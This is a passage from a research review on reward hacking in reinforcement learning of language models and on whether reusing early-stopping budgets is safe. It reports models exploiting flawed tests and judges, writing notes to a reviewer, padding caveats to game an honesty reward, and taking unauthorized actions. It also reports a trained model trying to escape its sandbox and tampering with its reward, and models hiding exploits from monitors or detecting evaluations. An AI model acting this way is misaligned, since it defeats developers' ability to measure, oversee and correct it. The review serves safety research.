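The rarer words took much longer than a constant rate implies. Prime Intellect attributes this to an early search phase. With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" would at first appear about once every five steps. Even so, the word appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe.

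The rates for the rare words are very uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, only one of which contained "Tuesday". The true rate for that word could easily be several times higher or lower. The results are compatible with those of *SimHack* because the words in the table share a model and a task, whereas the policies that broke the pattern in the coding experiments differed in more than their starting rates.

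In other runs, Prime Intellect kept the same hidden bonus for the word "silver" but varied the visible task, which was to write a short text that obeyed rules such as "no commas". When the model had to obey every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and exploitation began at step 38. With only the easiest rule, which the model already obeyed, exploitation began at step 47. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving at the visible task, and exploitation began at step 77. The bonus word seems to spread fastest when the model can't earn more reward from the visible task. This fits the results of Khalifa and colleagues, who saw cheating after honest performance levelled off.

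In one comparison, model size alone made little difference. Exploitation began at step 64 in the model with 1 billion parameters and at step 66 in the model with 3 billion. But when the prompt allowed the models to optimize for any scoring pattern, exploitation began at step 51 in the smaller model and did not begin within 100 steps in the larger one.

### Counting rewarded exploits

The starting rate also leaves out how often the proxy accepts an exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both rates into **exposure**, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. If an exploit makes up 1% of responses and the proxy accepts it 60% of the time, a step with 256 responses has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5.

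The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using language models as judges. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model hardly ever produced such answers on its own, so the researchers planted 14 kinds of them in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They defined the onset of exploitation as the point where one kind of exploit had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

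Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone identified only 6 of these exploits. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps to onset. By onset, each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. They predicted the right exploit in nine, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted window. But in the six runs with only two planted exploits, onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a stopping budget set at the predicted step would have ended training too late.

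The number of rewarded exploits may therefore be a better unit than steps when the starting rate changes. It probably does not carry over between step sizes, though the researchers used only one learning rate and so did not test this. In the earlier worked example, with 256 responses per step and a step size of 0.1, the model produces roughly 1,750 exploits before onset, whether the exploit starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Doubling the step size cuts that number by about half.

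The count also depends on the task. Exploits took over only on hard problems, where an exposure of 1.92 could be enough. On easy problems, even exploits with exposures of up to 9.4 did not take over within 300 steps. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only rewarded response to a prompt, and GRPO then gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

### Different flaws, models and training histories

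Changing only the flaw in the proxy can change when exploitation begins several-fold. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a language-model judge that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature. The table shows the onset of exploitation in steps.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
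|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | None |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

A budget of 100 steps would have stopped every run on instructions before onset, but two runs on health questions would already have reached it. Features that occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps tended to reach onset sooner, though this pattern rests on only six runs. For the fixed format, Wang and colleagues got onsets from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds they used to define onset.

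Beigi and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same amount of training on incomplete tests. By the end, exploits made up 8% of responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. A developer who had tested only the smallest model would probably have considered the budget safe, so reusing a budget on a larger model is risky.

They also show that past training can make exploitation begin sooner without raising its visible rate. After the 14-billion-parameter model had learned to exploit the incomplete tests, they rewarded it using the complete ones for 80 steps, and exploits fell from 40% to 3% of responses. When they brought back the incomplete tests, exploits reached a quarter of responses in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

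Asking the model about exploits gave an earlier warning than watching for them. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model faulty solutions and asked whether they were correct, whether they would pass a limited set of tests, and how. At some checkpoints, the model often answered all three questions well even though fewer than 5% of its responses were exploits. Twenty steps after these checkpoints, exploits made up 37% of responses on average.

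Khalifa and colleagues likewise found that a low initial cheating rate can hide the effect of earlier training. The models they fine-tuned on data with a few cheating examples all began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating, but the susceptible ones learned to cheat within 100 steps. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, its cheating rate stayed near zero. When they varied the share of cheating examples, all three small models began cheating later at 5% than at 10% or 20%.

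### Rare exploits and undetected ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theoretical reason why rare exploits can grow at such different speeds. They consider tests that accept every correct response and some exploits. Let p be the probability that the tests accept a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are exploits. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the log odds of an exploit against a correct response change at the rate

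p(1 − p) · (L + qD).

D measures how differently the parameters affect exploits and correct responses, and is never negative. L is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. When exploits are rare, q is close to zero, so whether their share grows depends mostly on L. L depends on how the model represents the task, which could explain why the starting rate did not determine when exploitation began in the coding experiments. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that exploitation began earlier for features that often accompany good answers.

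Moya and colleagues also prove that developers cannot detect these exploits from the training record alone, even if it contains every prompt, response, test result and gradient. Training would produce the same record, with the same probability, if all the accepted responses were correct. To tell the two cases apart, developers need outside information about which responses are correct.

The *SimHack* researchers had that information because they knew both loopholes in advance and could run the full tests on every response. Without a complete check, a detector may miss a kind of exploit. The simulator will then learn to treat that exploit as correct or as an ordinary failure, and may predict an onset long after the real one.

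## Safety arguments that rest on early stopping

A developer who reuses a stopping budget relies on an argument that the new training run will be safe. Six UK industries write out their safety arguments as safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define one as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They designed their framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, but note that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training.

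For a reused budget, the argument has four premises:

1. With optimizer A, training against this proxy was safe up to budget B.
2. The new run uses the same proxy and measures B in the same way.
3. Either the new optimizer is no stronger than A, or B is a worst-case bound.
4. The tests on A's policies would have revealed any rare but severe exploit.

The conclusion is that the new run will be safe up to B.

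If B is a worst-case bound, the developer needs the earlier run mainly to estimate quantities in the bound, such as how often the reference policy causes harm. This resembles what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, in which the developer assumes that some models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing harm and shows that the restrictions still hold.

If B is not a worst-case bound, the safety argument depends entirely on the earlier run. Optimizer A then serves as a red team, a group that looks for ways a system could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues' standard argument that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies. Optimizer A likewise has to be about as good at finding exploits as the optimizer that replaces it.

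### Evidence that the first run was safe

One clean run is weak evidence, because runs of the same recipe can differ greatly. After five clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and bringing it below 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, takes about 3,000. A failed run need not cause a catastrophe, since the developer may notice the problem before deployment. But nobody will repeat a large training run thousands of times, so the case for safety needs other evidence too.

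The developer also has to judge safety by the true objective. If they use a second imperfect score instead, the premise applies only to that score. In the rubric experiments, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

### Measuring the budget in the same way

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with GRPO. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the company replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement reset the measured KL to zero without returning the model to its starting point.

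Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from 0.01% to 1% before the reference policy is replaced, and from 1% to 50% afterward. The two KL divergences are 0.04 and 1.61 nats, so a budget of 2 nats would allow both. The KL divergence from the original reference policy is 3.91 nats, which exceeds the budget.

A per-token KL budget allows more total divergence as responses get longer. At 0.001 nats per token, the limit is 1 nat for a 1,000-token response and about 33 nats for a response of 32,768 tokens, the maximum in DeepSeek's first stage. Models may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes this objection to comparing how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models predict each token, since Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. KL per token has the same problem, which measuring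 KL per response avoids.

A developer could establish this premise by keeping one reference policy throughout, calculating KL per response on the same prompts in both runs, and recomputing the old run's figures with the new code. Showing that the proxy is the same is harder in production, where the training tasks keep changing.

### Comparing the strength of two optimizers

No single scale ranks optimizers by strength. Evolution strategies needed fewer samples than GRPO to raise scores on arithmetic puzzles, yet produced no exploits in a test where GRPO sometimes did. "No stronger" therefore has to mean no better at reaching harmful policies within the budget B, which is close to what the argument is supposed to show. The most direct test would be to run both optimizers on several proxies with known exploits and compare the true objective at B, though the results would cover only similar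 exploits.

General measures of capability are a poor substitute. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

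Any comparison of strength can also go out of date quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The models' loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

The cause of the change is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was probably catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is.

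If the improvement is real, its cause makes little difference to someone reusing a budget, because a model from before the jump is a poor proxy for one from after it. The old budget may still hold, since a policy five times larger peaked at almost the same KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But developers would have to check their budgets more often than they did when models improved slowly.

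### Establishing a worst-case bound

A developer can avoid comparing optimizers by proving a bound. A proof based on KL divergence requires evidence that the proxy's errors have light tails, while one based on a density-ratio cap requires evidence that the reference policy rarely causes harm. The developer can instead verify the system's behaviour against a mathematical description of its environment.

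*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components: a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that produces a proof or a quantitative bound. The guarantee holds for any optimizer, but only relative to the world model and the specification.

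But the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans that pass verification is dangerous, and these plans score highest because they ignore a real hazard. A plan picked at random from those that pass has a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. If an optimizer takes the best of 100 plans drawn this way, the chance is 1%. If it takes the best of 10,000, the chance is 63%.

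Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overapproximate possible effects where feasible, meaning it should cover everything that could happen and some things that could not. For example, if a car needs between 20 and 30 metres to brake and the world model allows for the whole range, only plans that are safe at 30 metres pass. A better search therefore cannot find a passing plan that depends on the car braking within 20 metres. However, the verifier also rejects some plans that would have been safe in practice.

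A system does not need a stopping budget for safety if its world model covers every relevant effect and its specification is right. If the world model might have gaps, limiting the search reduces the risk, as the example shows. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's prediction errors during deployment and using them to correct the safety estimates. This can help only if the errors become visible before they cause serious harm.

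### Finding rare exploits in advance

Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour and are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment. If an exploit occurs once in 100,000 responses, a test of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. In a service that produces 10 million responses a day, it would occur about 100 times a day.

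Larger tests help, but they still rely on deployment resembling the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver intervening. That record could stop being a good guide if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained.

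Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from demonstrations, the best way to find out whether the model is capable of a task. They regard the failure of reinforcement learning to bring out a capability as less informative. A calibration run searches by reinforcement learning, so a developer should also teach the model some known exploits and see whether the proxy rewards them.

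Developers can test their detection methods by planting exploits. If a method finds all 50 planted exploits, it probably misses fewer than 6% of exploits of the same kind. The result is weak evidence of how well the method finds kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### What production records add

Most of the controlled experiments used one proxy with a known flaw. In production, a model trains on many tasks, or environments, each with its own way of computing reward. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has thousands of them, according to 凤凰网.

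Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company added environments so quickly that exploits and misconfigurations began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them, including exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors. A budget measured on one month's mixture of environments may therefore be applied to a different proxy the next month.

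In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. It had also been adding too many caveats to earn a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour. Staff chose the stopping point by looking at the model's behaviour. The company does not give the number of steps or the KL divergence, so it is unclear from its account whether a fixed budget would have stopped the run in time.

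The records give little support to the premise that testing would reveal severe exploits. Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit rewards only late in training, and human reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings about environments as false alarms. In 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In research on repairing alignment failures, Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

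Exploitation can also affect behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable real environments. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

The experiment shows that a developer who calibrates a budget only on task performance could miss a serious kind of damage, though not how much harm a typical mixture would cause, because Anthropic selected the environments for their flaws. *SimHack* also cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) among its evidence that training can discover rare exploits and quickly amplify them.

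### Whether developers publish budgets

A limited search found no developer that publishes a step or divergence budget as a safety measure, although a safety framework or system card may contain one. The closest example is in *DeepSeek-R1*. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but Guo and colleagues used preference-model rewards only in the last 400, because they had found that more steps with those rewards could lead the model to exploit them. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. These settings are for one company's model and rewards, and the paper does not present them as safe limits for other optimizers.

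Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would limit how capable a model becomes in pretraining, but not how far reinforcement learning moves it from a reference policy.

The debate about limiting pretraining perplexity is still relevant to stopping budgets, because developers can work around almost any published number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. A company could similarly stay within a KL budget by replacing the reference policy more often. Kaplan adds that a limit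 on pretraining alone could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures.

### Comparing the repairs

The table compares four ways to strengthen the argument for a reused budget.

| Repair | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate with an optimizer at least as strong | A second run on the scale of the real one | Exploits that the tests miss |
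| Add a safety margin | Lost gains on the true objective | Shifts larger than the margin |
| Recalibrate after every change of recipe | Repeated runs and true judgements | Chance variation and unnoticed changes |
| Replace KL with a density-ratio cap | Less room for useful changes | Harm that the reference policy already causes |

Calibrating with a stronger optimizer addresses the premise about strength. A developer training its most capable model may not have a stronger optimizer, but it can make the calibration run more likely to find exploits by drawing more responses per prompt or, as Khalifa and colleagues did, by adding exploits to the fine-tuning data. Such a run should usually give a cautious stopping point, but the developer has to keep the resulting model contained.

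Leaving a small margin before the peak gives up little of the gain, because the true objective changes little there. The next table uses Gao and colleagues' formulas to show how much of the peak gain remains under a smaller KL budget.

| KL budget as a share of KL at the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |

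Some shifts in the experiments were much larger than a factor of two. For example, when Beigi and colleagues trained their model on a flawed test suite for the second time, exploits spread about 7.5 times as fast. If the original step budget stopped PPO at its peak, dividing that budget by 7.5 to cover such a shift would keep only about 40% of the peak gain. This assumes that KL grows with the square of the step count, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs.

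Recalibrating after every change takes a lot of compute, even in small experiments. The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 28 GPU-hours each, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. Simulations and smaller models need less compute, but the developer then has to show that their results carry over. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke certification if new evidence invalidates the case. For a stopping budget, the developer could agree in advance which changes require a new calibration, such as a different learning rate, prompt order, reference policy or tool.

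A density-ratio cap removes the need to compare optimizers, but it is hard to apply to a policy that has already moved far from the reference policy. A developer could calculate each finished response's probability under both policies, discard any response whose ratio exceeds 1,000, and substitute a fresh response from the reference policy. No response would then be more than 1,001 times as likely as under the reference policy. But at a KL of 10 nats, the average log ratio is 10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. The developer would probably have to discard most responses, including many whose differences from the reference policy are harmless. With an agent, the developer would also have to run the check before each action, because discarding a finished response does not undo what the agent has done.

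### Early stopping as one layer of protection

A stopping budget can reduce risk even if it cannot support a safety case alone. Enforcing it adds almost no overhead, and it can limit the growth of exploits that nobody has identified. Marklund and colleagues argue that the right limit on capability can prevent catastrophe and still leave a useful system, although their theorem does not specify what that limit is.

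Stopping a run also has an advantage over penalising the exploits that a monitor detects. *SimHack* warns that such penalties can teach a model to hide its exploits. Stopping does not teach the model anything. However, a developer who repeated training until the monitor reported no exploits would still tend to select policies that evade the monitor.

A budget adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the other safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, an engineering method for calculating how failures combine. If a budget and a monitor each miss 1% of dangerous exploits, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% get past both. If half of the exploits that the budget misses also get past the monitor, 0.5% get past both, fifty times as many. Such overlap is likely if the developer used the same monitor to calibrate the budget, because an exploit that the monitor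 cannot detect would also have made the calibration run look safe. Using separate human judgements for the calibration would reduce the overlap.
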